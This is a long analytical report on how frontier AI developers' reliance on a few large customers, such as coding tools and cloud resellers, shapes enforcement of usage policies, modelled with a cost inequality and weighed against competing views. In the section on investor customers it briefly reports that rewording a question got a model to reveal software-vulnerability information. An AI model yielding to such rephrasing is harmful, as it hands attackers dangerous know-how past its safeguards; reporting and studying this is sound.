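# Frontier AI developers' reliance on a few large customers, and what it does to enforcement

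## How frontier models reach users through other companies

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a few companies train them, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI and Google. Some people use these models through the developer's own app. Others use a product or platform that belongs to another company, called an intermediary, which passes their requests to the model. The person or organisation whose request the model answers is the end user.

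Most of the intermediaries that matter here are coding tools or cloud resellers. Coding tools, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, write and edit software with one or more developers' models. Cloud resellers are large cloud companies that sell a developer's models through their own platforms and put the charge on their own bills. For Claude, the investment-research firm Sacra lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. (Google is therefore both a developer and a reseller of a competitor's models.)

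Developers set rules on what people may do with their models. Much of their revenue comes through a few intermediaries, so they have to enforce those rules partly against the companies that pay them most. Much of the public evidence on how this works out comes from Anthropic, which disclosed more than its rivals in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Anthropic also publishes the contract it offers business customers. Other developers write their own terms, and a large customer may negotiate changes to the standard ones.

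### One request and the contracts behind it

A programmer at a small firm asks a coding tool to find out why a payment page keeps crashing. The tool gathers the files that look relevant, adds its own standing instructions (how to format an edit, which commands the model may run) and sends everything to the model through the model developer's API, the interface that takes requests from other companies' software and meters them for billing. The model returns text, often a request to open another file or run a test. The tool does so and sends back the result. This loop may run dozens of times before the programmer sees a corrected page, and every request reaches the developer under the coding tool's account.

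The programmer has a contract, usually a subscription, with the company that makes the coding tool, and that company has a contract with the developer. The programmer has no contract with the developer covering this request. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the coding tool company is the "Customer" and may use Claude to power products for its own customers and end users. Someone who uses Claude's own app instead accepts Anthropic's consumer terms directly and is responsible for whatever happens under the account. Some coding tools also let programmers use their own API key, in which case the key's owner is the developer's customer.

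Now suppose the coding tool buys Claude through Amazon. The request goes to Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, and Amazon sends the bill. This adds a contract between the coding tool and Amazon, but Anthropic remains involved. In an older version of its Bedrock terms, Anthropic contracts with the customer about how the customer may use Claude, and relies on Amazon for usage data to check compliance. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google Cloud customers follow the same pattern. In both, the usage data excludes the text of prompts and answers, which limits what Anthropic can see. Government agencies that order Claude from the reseller Carahsoft also accept usage rules from Anthropic.

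A programmer may reach a developer's model through two other companies, a coding tool company and a cloud reseller. The programmer pays the coding tool company, which pays the reseller, which pays the developer. The developer's usage rules, however, apply directly to the coding tool company.

### How the rules pass down to end users

A usage policy is a developer's list of what people may and may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses for everyone, including weapons development, malware and the sexual exploitation of children. It adds conditions for uses that can seriously affect an individual. For instance, a company that screens job applicants with Claude must have a qualified person review each recommendation and must tell the applicant that AI helped produce it. Companies must also meet further requirements for some kinds of product, such as telling users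 of a public chatbot that it is an AI.

Anthropic addresses this policy to anyone who submits a request, including cloud customers and the end users of products built on Claude. But a programmer who has only signed up for a coding tool has made no agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic instead reaches the programmer through the company that makes the tool, using what contract lawyers call a flow-down, in which one party to a contract takes responsibility for getting people further along the chain to follow the same rules.

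Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including its end users' requests. The customer and its end users may use the service only in line with the usage policy. If an end user breaks the policy, Anthropic may suspend the customer. If an outsider sues Anthropic over that breach, the customer must defend the case and pay any judgment. The contract's usual cap on damages, a year's fees, does not apply to this duty, so in principle a single end user's breach could cost the customer more than it spends on the model.

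The company that makes the coding tool can largely decide how to get its end users to follow Anthropic's prohibitions. The obvious way is to include them in its own terms of service, which gives it grounds to close the account of a programmer who violates them. The company must also cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and how it uses the model.

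The older cloud terms are less strict, requiring the customer only to use "reasonable efforts" (Anthropic's wording for Google Cloud) to make its end users comply. An intermediary that screened its users sensibly but missed a criminal would have met that requirement. Under the current direct terms, the same intermediary could still be suspended, because a user's breach is sufficient grounds regardless of the customer's diligence.

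The rules also vary more between customers than a single published policy suggests. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different use restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. It also lets customers in fields such as cybersecurity apply for looser automatic filters. Two customers can therefore get different treatment for the same request without any favouritism, which makes it harder for outsiders to recognise leniency.

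### The steps of enforcement

Enforcement covers any step a developer takes against a breach of its rules. From mildest to most severe, the steps are roughly these:

1. Blocked request. An automatic filter stops an answer, or part of one, while the rest of the service carries on. A block may also catch innocent work, and Anthropic does not treat one as proof of a breach.
2. Warning. The developer tells the customer what it suspects and asks for a change.
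3. Slower service. The developer limits how many requests the customer can send in a given time, which engineers call throttling.
4. Loss of a feature or of newer models. The customer keeps its account but gets a poorer product than its competitors do.
5. Suspension. Access stops, and can start again once the customer has dealt with the problem.
6. Cutoff. The developer ends the customer's direct access to its models.

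The order is approximate. A company that sells a coding tool might well prefer a day's suspension to a month without the newest model if its subscribers expect that model on the day of its release.

Blocking a request affects one programmer, while throttling or suspending an intermediary's whole account affects everyone who uses the tool, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. To stop one end user without affecting the others, the developer needs either the intermediary's help or some way to tell the tool's users apart.

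Under its standard terms, Anthropic can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its end users is breaking the rules. It has to make only reasonable efforts to give written notice, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Ending the contract over a serious breach takes longer, because Anthropic must give 30 days' notice and the customer can keep the contract by fixing the breach within that time. Where the law forbids the service, Anthropic can end the contract immediately. Suspension is therefore the practical tool in an emergency, and a developer that ends a contract has normally had weeks to think about the lost revenue.

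Anthropic can also end the contract without a breach, again on 30 days' notice. A customer can leave even sooner. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasted customers' freedom to leave with Anthropic's commitment to pay billions for computing whether or not they stay.

### Three situations that "policing" runs together

People who ask whether developers police their customers may mean one of three things. A customer might break the developer's rules, a customer's users might break them, or a customer might compete with the developer. These situations involve different wrongs, though one of them may involve no wrong at all, and they affect the developer's interests differently.

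In a customer breach, the intermediary itself breaks the rules. It might offer Claude in a country where Anthropic does not allow it, resell access without permission, open extra accounts to avoid detection, or route its traffic through cheap consumer subscriptions, all of which Anthropic forbids. Asking the intermediary to investigate itself is unlikely to work, so the developer has to find the breach and act on it alone. Acting puts revenue at risk because the offender is also the paying customer.

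In a user breach, someone further down the chain misuses the intermediary's product, for example by using a coding tool to write ransomware. The intermediary may know nothing about it, and may be quite willing to close the account once it does. The difficulty is mostly that neither company has all the relevant knowledge. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines firms that modify another company's model, either by training it further or by scaffolding, which means building software around the model to extend what it can do. This covers coding tools, but not a cloud reseller that passes a model on unchanged. The paper argues that the company that trained the model is unlikely to foresee or mitigate every risk these changes create, and that the firm making them may know too little about the underlying model to spot the dangers. The paper is more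 concerned with the modification itself than with the conduct of individual end users, but the same split in knowledge affects both.

A customer can be or become a developer's rival without anyone misusing the developer's models. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August 2026 that SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, had completed its purchase of the company. According to *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI was planning two weeks later to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November because of the purchase. Rivalry is usually less clear-cut than this. For example, Cursor also offers its own model, Composer, and Anthropic sells a coding product, Claude Code, to the same programmers its coding-tool customers serve.

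These categories can overlap. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product or train competing models, so a rival that trains on Claude's answers is also in breach of contract. A user's breach can also become the customer's if the customer learns of the ransomware and leaves the account open, which would be hard to reconcile with the reasonable efforts required under the older cloud terms.

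A developer that acts against a large customer because the customer or its users broke the rules stands to lose money. If the customer is a rival, the developer may also gain, since acting weakens a competitor and might win over some of its users. Cutting off a rival therefore shows that the developer can do without that customer's revenue, but it is weak evidence that the developer would cut off an equally large customer over malware.

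### The question and three answers

It is unclear whether reliance on a few large customers makes a developer less willing to enforce its rules against them, and how much of their end users' conduct the developer can see. One view is that dependence makes developers lenient, because a company that would lose a large part of its income along with one customer will be slow to look for breaches and will take the mildest step when it finds them. A second view is that developers can police large customers well enough, because those customers need the models and have their own strong reasons to keep their users in order. A third view is that developers already have too much power over the companies that build on their models. Along these lines, Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the final say over a consequential action should ordinarily belong to the organisation that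 deploys the model and bears the consequences.

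## The view that dependence makes developers lenient

The company that decides whether a customer has broken the rules also bills that customer, which raises the worry that it will be lenient. Parts of this argument appear in writing for investors. Sacra's profile of Anthropic lists customer concentration and enforcement as a single risk, because big buyers can take their spending elsewhere and "enforcement can remove paid usage as well as protect the platform". An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has called on developers to enforce their existing policies against companies that reach the models through an API, which implies that enforcement has fallen short.

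Those who argue that AI developers go easy on customers because of what they pay usually draw analogies with auditors, rating agencies and advertising platforms. They rarely name a customer that a developer caught breaking its rules and spared. (Some writers see the opposite conflict of interest. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns that developers may degrade or deny service to customers they compete with.) The lack of a named case is only weak evidence against the claim, since neither the developer nor the customer would have much reason to disclose one. For now, the argument depends on mechanisms that could produce leniency, some of which have better evidence than others.

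### Taking the money elsewhere

In August 2025, the week OpenAI released GPT-5, VentureBeat reported that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and "could switch providers with relatively little friction". GitHub's owner, Microsoft, had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it had its own reason to prefer a different supplier.

A company whose coding tool offers several developers' models can punish one of those developers without closing its account with them. It can change which model answers by default, or send routine work to a cheaper one. Billing by use makes this easy. According to Sacra, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of service that Anthropic had yet to deliver, which is less than it earned in the third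 quarter. Most of its future revenue therefore depends on customers continuing to choose Claude.

Some customers have already moved to other models. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. As far as anyone has reported, neither company was reacting to enforcement, but a customer angry about a suspension would have the same options.

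Leaving a developer is harder for large customers than this view suggests. According to figures cited by VentureBeat, 66% of enterprises upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider rather than switching. A coding tool that drops a model its subscribers want also risks losing those subscribers. A customer's threat to leave is strongest when a rival's model is about as good, which is often the case because several developers release new models every few months.

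### Bargaining over the rules

A large customer may not need to break the published rules if it can negotiate different ones. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, pointed out that a company in an industry excluded by a developer's policy may still get access through a permissive private contract. The company and its clients then know what the model is used for, while regulators and the public may assume that the published policy applies. Klyman gave weapons manufacturers as a possible example but did not name one. It was also unclear how much developers' contracts with cloud companies changed the developers' usage policies.

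Such exceptions can depend on the commercial relationship, as they do under Microsoft's rules for models sold through its Azure cloud, including OpenAI's. Any customer can adjust how sensitive the content filters are, but only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can ask to turn the filters off or change the abuse monitoring. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when monitoring is modified and no person reviews the flagged material.

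*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes how this affected a startup that handles sensitive data. The startup applied to have the filters modified because they were blocking legitimate prompts. Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and added that it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer. The stated reason concerned the startup's account status, not what it was building, though there is a decent case for relaxing safeguards only for customers the staff know. This is one complaint, and it concerns a reseller's policy rather than a developer's.

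The best-documented case of customers changing a developer's safeguards concerns data logging at Anthropic. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required that customers let it store their data for 30 days. Until then, many business customers had relied on zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after answering. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it would miss the pattern.

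Customers objected at once. The day after the release, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the new requirement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) later listed Fable's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. In August, OpenAI announced a way to monitor its frontier models for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

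By early September Anthropic had given way and announced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until that was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Willing (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that enterprise customers were "beginning to exert influence over how frontier AI providers design their safety architectures".

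That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that dependence makes developers lenient. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on the change, so the pressure came from a large part of the market rather than one indispensable customer. Many were banks, law firms and healthcare companies with their own legal duties about who may hold their data. No one had accused them of misuse. The new system still analyses a rolling window of traffic automatically, which preserves much of what Anthropic wanted from the 30-day rule.

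Two details support the pessimists. Before the new system, eligible customers could use the models under an arrangement that Anthropic itself had described as inadequate for catching the worst misuse. Under the new system, warnings can go straight to the customer's staff without Anthropic's employees having to review them. This is sensible when a thief is using a bank's stolen password, but it is a poor way to catch a customer that is itself breaking the rules, because that customer receives the evidence against it.

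Exceptions to logging also go through Anthropic's commercial side. The company directs questions about zero data retention to its sales team and handles requests one organisation at a time. Its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that models such as Fable 5.1 require 30-day data storage unless Anthropic has expressly exempted the organisation using them. A customer can therefore raise logging while negotiating price, where large buyers already get good terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) put the effect of new model prices and contractual discounts at about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

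### Customers that supply computing power or capital

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, and Fortune (2026) lists all three among Anthropic's backers. Later the same month, Fortune (2026) put Amazon's investment at some $8 billion, with up to $25 billion more committed. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power, under a hosting commitment that Sacra puts at at least $121.3 billion. OpenAI has been in a similar position. The finance newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which also owns part of the company.

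A developer that suspended one of these resellers would antagonize the company that runs its servers. The reseller could hurt the developer without breaking a contract, by delaying agreement to the next expansion of capacity or by promoting a competing model to the same buyers.

The shareholdings give investors less control than their size suggests. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by strategic business partners. An investor also loses money if a scandal damages the developer, so it has some reason to want the rules enforced. Amazon's influence has pushed towards caution at least once. Its researchers reportedly found that rewording a question could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and Fortune described Amazon as the trigger for Anthropic's resulting clash with the federal government.

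### Delay

A developer that investigates a customer slowly keeps earning revenue from that customer in the meantime. Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so it may book sales to a customer well before it finds a breach and ends access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company described this gap as common across the industry. A customer that spends $550 million a year brings in about $10.6 million for every week an investigation runs.

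Dependence on a large customer can make a developer lenient even if nobody decides to protect that customer. An employee who suspends a large account by mistake will hear about it within the hour from the customer and thousands of its users, while one who asks for another week of analysis will probably hear nothing. Investigators who respond to that difference will tend to act more slowly on large accounts, even if they care about the rules and no manager ever mentions revenue.

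### The argument as an inequality

A developer that suspects a customer of serious misuse can keep the customer or cut it off, and a simple model can compare the two choices over one year. Let R be the developer's yearly revenue from the customer, p the chance that the misuse becomes known, and H the cost to the developer if it does, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Keeping the customer is worth R − p × H.

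After a cutoff, the developer recovers some share q of the revenue from other buyers, for instance because programmers move to another tool that uses the same model. It may also suffer retaliation, at a cost T. Cutting the customer off is therefore worth q × R − T. The developer gains from a cutoff when that is the larger amount, which rearranges to:

p × H > (1 − q) × R + T

A customer that supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion would have brought in about $550 million. That share is roughly half of what VentureBeat attributed to Cursor and GitHub Copilot together. With T at zero, if Anthropic recovered none of the revenue, cutting off the customer would pay only if the expected cost of keeping it exceeded $550 million. If Anthropic recovered 80%, the threshold would fall to $110 million. The values of q and T are illustrative, since no developer has published either.

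The threshold applies to p and H multiplied together, so misuse that is unlikely to come out has to be extremely expensive before a cutoff pays:

| Chance that the misuse becomes known | Cost needed if no revenue is recovered | Cost needed if 80% is recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $55 billion | $11 billion |
| 10% | $5.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $1.1 billion | $220 million |

The leniency argument therefore depends heavily on secrecy. Klyman reported that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies. Where outsiders can't see enforcement, p depends mostly on whether victims, journalists and the police trace the harm back to a particular model.

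The recovery rate matters nearly as much, and it probably differs between customers. Programmers who want Claude and lose it in one coding tool can get it in another or from Anthropic directly, while those who mainly like the tool will stay and use whatever model it offers next. T might be close to zero for a coding tool that has no other dealings with the developer, but it could be larger than R for a cloud company that also supplies the developer's computing power.

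Profit would be a better measure than revenue, because a developer that loses a customer no longer has to answer that customer's requests. If answering them cost half of what the customer paid, both thresholds would halve, to $275 million and $55 million. How much a developer saves depends on its computing contracts. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under its existing commitments in the year from September 2026, even if it loses customers. But it also bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, according to Sacra. It might have bought less with one fewer large customer.

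The inequality uses the revenue from a customer in dollars, not as a share of the developer's total, so a large customer can become more expensive to lose even as its share falls. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. That is about three times the $550 million in the example, though their average share was smaller than the example customer's. A larger company also has more to lose from a scandal, so H will have grown too, and it's hard to say whether it grew faster than the revenue from each large customer. A customer's share still matters if losing that customer could frighten investors or leave the developer unable to pay its bills.

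### Harm to other people and milder steps

H includes only the developer's own losses. Suppose criminals use a coding tool to attack hospitals and do $1 billion of damage. If there is a 10% chance that someone traces the attack to the model, and the developer would then lose $500 million, its expected cost is $50 million, which is below even the lower threshold of $110 million. On these invented numbers, the developer does better to keep the customer, although the hospitals lose far more than the customer is worth to the developer.

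Contracts can widen that gap. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer pay if an outsider sues over an end user's breach. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) recorded similar protection for developers. Newman and Sawicki's *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) found that providers' terms sharply limit how much injured users can recover and restrict their access to the courts. A hospital that never agreed to those terms isn't bound by them, but to sue the developer it would first have to find out which model the attackers used.

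Some developers may give weight to harm they will never pay for. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down how much the company would give up for safety. But the legal duty doesn't specify how much revenue the company should give up to prevent a given harm, and acting against a large customer could cost it a lot.

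The inequality also leaves out options between a cutoff and doing nothing, such as sending a warning or restricting a feature. Microsoft typically gives Azure customers a chance to explain or fix a problem, unless the abuse is severe or repeated. If a warning costs nothing and removes 70% of the expected cost, only the remaining 30% counts in favor of a cutoff. In the worked example, that raises the thresholds from $550 million to about $1.8 billion, and from $110 million to about $370 million.

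A developer that only warns a large customer may be protecting its revenue, or it may have found a mild remedy that works. A fair test would compare the warning with how the same developer treated a small customer for the same breach.

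## The views that large customers can be policed, and that developers already have too much power over them

People who expect developers to police large customers can accept the leniency argument's inequality, under which a cutoff pays when p × H, the expected cost of misuse that becomes known, exceeds (1 − q) × R + T, the revenue the developer can't recover plus the cost of retaliation. But they expect the developer to recover most of the revenue (high q), retaliation to cost little (low T) and misuse that becomes known to cost a great deal (very large H).

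OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it typically relies on custom contracts to make sure that large partners follow its terms. Its contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. No developer could negotiate like that with thousands of small customers, so a large one may be easier to supervise even though losing it costs more.

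### Capacity that another customer will buy

A developer with more demand than computing power can suspend one customer and sell the same chips' time to others. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* in April 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson reasoned that AI companies will run their chips regardless, so the real cost of serving one customer is the business of another who has to wait. His example was Microsoft, whose Azure cloud grew more slowly than investors expected because the company kept chips for its own products, including GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said Azure's growth would have exceeded 40% if it had received all the chips that came online over two quarters.

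A queue of buyers raises q and could push it above 1. Large customers often get discounts, and Kahn reported that Anthropic has offered businesses lower rates in return for multi-year minimum spending. If a suspended customer paid 80 cents for service that the next buyer gets at the list price of a dollar, the developer recovers 125% of the lost revenue. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave limited computing power as one of two reasons for cutting back supply to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly buying.

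This reason fails when capacity is plentiful. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so the company has to guess demand that far ahead. If it guesses too high, the chips a suspended customer was using sit idle while Anthropic keeps paying for them. Thompson thought the shortage would end eventually, though that point felt "further away than ever". A developer might therefore be more willing to enforce the same rules when chips are scarce than when they are plentiful.

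Scarcity also makes customers that supply chips harder to lose. By Kahn's count, Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. SpaceX now owns Cursor. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the research firm IDC, suggested in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that access to SpaceX's computing power may explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor when OpenAI decided to stop. This is an outsider's inference about motive, but it fits the inequality, because a shortage raises q for ordinary customers and T for suppliers.

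### Users who move to the developer's own product

A developer that sells its own coding product may win the users whom a cutoff displaces. Suppose a programmer pays a coding tool $20 a month, of which the tool passes $10 to the developer. If 60% of the tool's programmers move to the developer's own product at the same price, the developer collects $12 for every $10 it lost, which makes q 1.2. (These figures are invented, and the developer would have to pay for support and marketing that the tool used to provide.)

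Anthropic's product, Claude Code, has grown large enough for this to matter. It brought in nearly $400 million a year in mid-2025 (VentureBeat, *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*), and by February 2026 the annual rate exceeded $2.5 billion (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). IDC expected OpenAI's similar product, Codex, to stand out more once Cursor stopped offering OpenAI's models as a built-in choice, and thought this partly explained why OpenAI would give up the revenue. IDC also said some of Cursor's OpenAI usage could shift to Codex or to programmers' own API keys.

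The economist Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, worked out when such a gain outweighs the lost sales. In the model, a single developer sells access to rival applications and also runs its own. It can give the rivals worse service than it gives itself, for example slower answers or fewer features. Some users then move to the developer's application, but some rivals stop buying. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with the earlier inequality, worse service for rivals pays when:

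a × m × s × [(1 − s) + r] > F

Here a is the share of an application's quality due to the model, m is the developer's profit margin on its own application, s is that application's market share, r is the share of each rival, and F is the access fees the developer gives up as rivals leave. If each rival has 10% of the market, the part of the formula containing s and r is about 0.05 for a developer whose application has 5% of the market and 0.24 for one whose application has 30%. Other things equal, the temptation is more than four times as strong for the developer with the larger product.

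Besanson's model covers competition, not misuse. Applying it to real companies relies partly on judgment, but with the inputs used, Anthropic had an elevated incentive to discriminate against rivals in coding agents and a low one in consumer products. Besanson also expected the incentive to weaken where rivals can switch models easily, as many coding tools can.

When a developer cuts off a customer, the customer's users may also prefer to stay where they are. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's models at about 5% of the platform's user traffic, so OpenAI had few Cursor users to win over. And if a customer sells something the developer doesn't offer, such as hospital billing software, the developer has no product for those users to move to.

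### Losses larger than one account

A scandal can hurt the whole company, while a cutoff loses one customer. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied an average of about 5% of its revenue each in the first nine months of 2026. In a hypothetical case, one of them is involved in serious misuse, and public exposure would cost Anthropic the equivalent of 10% of its revenue. Leaving retaliation aside, a cutoff makes financial sense if the chance of exposure is above 50%, assuming Anthropic recovers none of the customer's revenue. If it recovers 80%, the threshold falls to 10%.

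H probably grows as models become more capable, since a customer can do more damage with them. OpenAI gave a version of this reason when it withheld its upcoming model, Astra, from Cursor, writing that it had "a new level of accountability" for how people used the model. The argument is weakest where outsiders are unlikely to trace the harm, because a low p can cancel out a very large H. A developer may also expect the coding tool, whose name the public knows, to take most of the blame.

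A developer has a much stronger reason to act when it is the victim. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one, and the better model's developer can lose sales even if no journalist or regulator hears of it. Thompson quoted Anthropic's account of three Chinese AI companies that generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Thompson argued that developers would prioritize stopping distillation to protect their prices. Enforcement is therefore likely to be stricter against customers that copy a model than against customers whose users harm strangers with it.

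### Customers that need the best models

Companies that make coding tools may need the developer as much as it needs them. When Anthropic cut back Windsurf's supply of Claude, Windsurf did not threaten to take its business elsewhere. Its announcement, now titled *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) and published by Cognition, which later bought the company, described Windsurf as "continuously willing to pay" and eager to keep recommending Claude. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) explained that coding startups need models from every major developer because the leading ones overtake each other every few months. A customer in that position can't retaliate much, so T is small.

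More expensive computing could strengthen the developers' position. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, applies the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper. Suppose a task costs $4 on the best model and $2 on a weaker one. If rising chip prices add $10 to each, the best model goes from costing twice as much to costing about 17% more. The weaker model may also need more computation to reach the same result, which would make it an even worse deal.

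But not every buyer needs the best model. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that some openly downloadable models were as good without the cost, and called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Cursor could instead use its new owner's Grok models. Mutual need protects a developer only while its model is clearly better for the customer's work.

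When a customer really does need a developer's model, that need helps most with the milder steps of enforcement. A company whose coding tool can't do without Claude will take a warning seriously, and Anthropic may never have to suspend it. A developer with strong control over its customers could therefore have cut off very few of them, much like a developer that was afraid to act.

### The objection that developers have too much discretion

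If q is above 1, the developer can profit from cutting off a customer that has done nothing wrong. With q at 1.2 and no retaliation, ending a $550 million account brings in an extra $110 million, even when p × H is zero. Critics of the developers' power worry about this case, in which the developer judges whether a customer has committed a breach and also competes with that customer.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, make the most direct case that developers already have too much power over their customers. They compare AI developers to internet providers that slowed down competing video and phone services, an industry Wheeler oversaw as chair of the US communications regulator. They accept that developers will build their own applications, but oppose a developer using its control of the model to hold back firms that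 depend on it. In one 2025 group of startups at the incubator Y Combinator, nine in ten had built their business around AI, and nearly all relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf as a "kill switch" against a competitor.

The founders who lost access made similar complaints. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, called Anthropic's decision disappointing and said Windsurf had offered to pay for the full capacity, Techzine reported. Windsurf warned in a statement that Anthropic's conduct would harm "many in the industry, not just Windsurf". Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Founders in a dispute with a supplier have reasons to put things this way, but their companies did depend on these suppliers, and Windsurf got less than a week's notice.

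Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, warned that a developer could hurt a customer it competes with by slowing the service, which is harder to detect than ending access. Developers also throttle customers as part of ordinary enforcement, so a customer whose requests slow down may not know whether the developer suspects a breach, is short of chips or wants to take its users. A developer's investments can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, a legal-software company that uses OpenAI's models, which gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over its other legal-software customers.

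Developers can cite safety as a reason to restrict access, and outsiders find that reason especially hard to check. A company that was left out may be unable to tell a sincere safety decision from a self-interested one. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Thompson took the danger seriously but noted that the limited release also helped Anthropic commercially, because it saved scarce computing power and made distillation harder. Besanson treated such restricted tiers as a separate way to disadvantage rivals, one that ordinary competition is slow to undo.

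Besanson and Celani's *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a legal essay that shares its title with Besanson's model, describes a pattern called "open early / closed late". A developer offers generous access while it wants others to build on its models, then tightens the terms once leaving has become expensive. Small firms have little recourse. Standard terms let Anthropic end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Europe's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a supplier but not those whose supplier drops them, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

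The charge that developers disguise commercial decisions as enforcement fits Cursor better than Windsurf. In Windsurf's case, Kaplan gave the commercial reason openly, saying it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI justified its decision on Cursor by citing earlier breaches by Elon Musk's other companies, while IDC noted that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misuse and that Codex stood to benefit. But Musk had also acknowledged under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI could have had both a well-founded fear of distillation and a commercial motive, and its statement doesn't show how much each one counted.

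Some experts doubt that developers have much lasting power, because a competitor may release a better model at any time. Ramzanali and Rajan replied that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for the few months that it stays ahead. A few months without the best model could ruin a small coding tool but would do much less harm to Cursor, which offers models from several developers. Developers can also depend on their customers. An article on the competition-policy site ProMarket argued in 2025 that OpenAI could close an important sales channel for Claude if it bought Windsurf. On that account, Anthropic was both a gatekeeper and a supplier at risk of losing its access to programmers.

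A developer that is harsh with competitors could still be lenient with a lucrative customer that doesn't threaten its own products, because both behaviors would follow from putting revenue first.

### Where the three views part

The size of the dependence is the most measurable point in dispute. The argument that developers will be lenient requires that a few customers supply revenue the developer can't easily replace. Those who expect enforcement think that other buyers or the developer's own product would make up most of the loss, and critics of developers' power think that the customers depend on the developer. A customer's share of revenue is only a partial measure of dependence, since the same 5% could be easy to replace in a chip shortage and very hard to replace in a glut.

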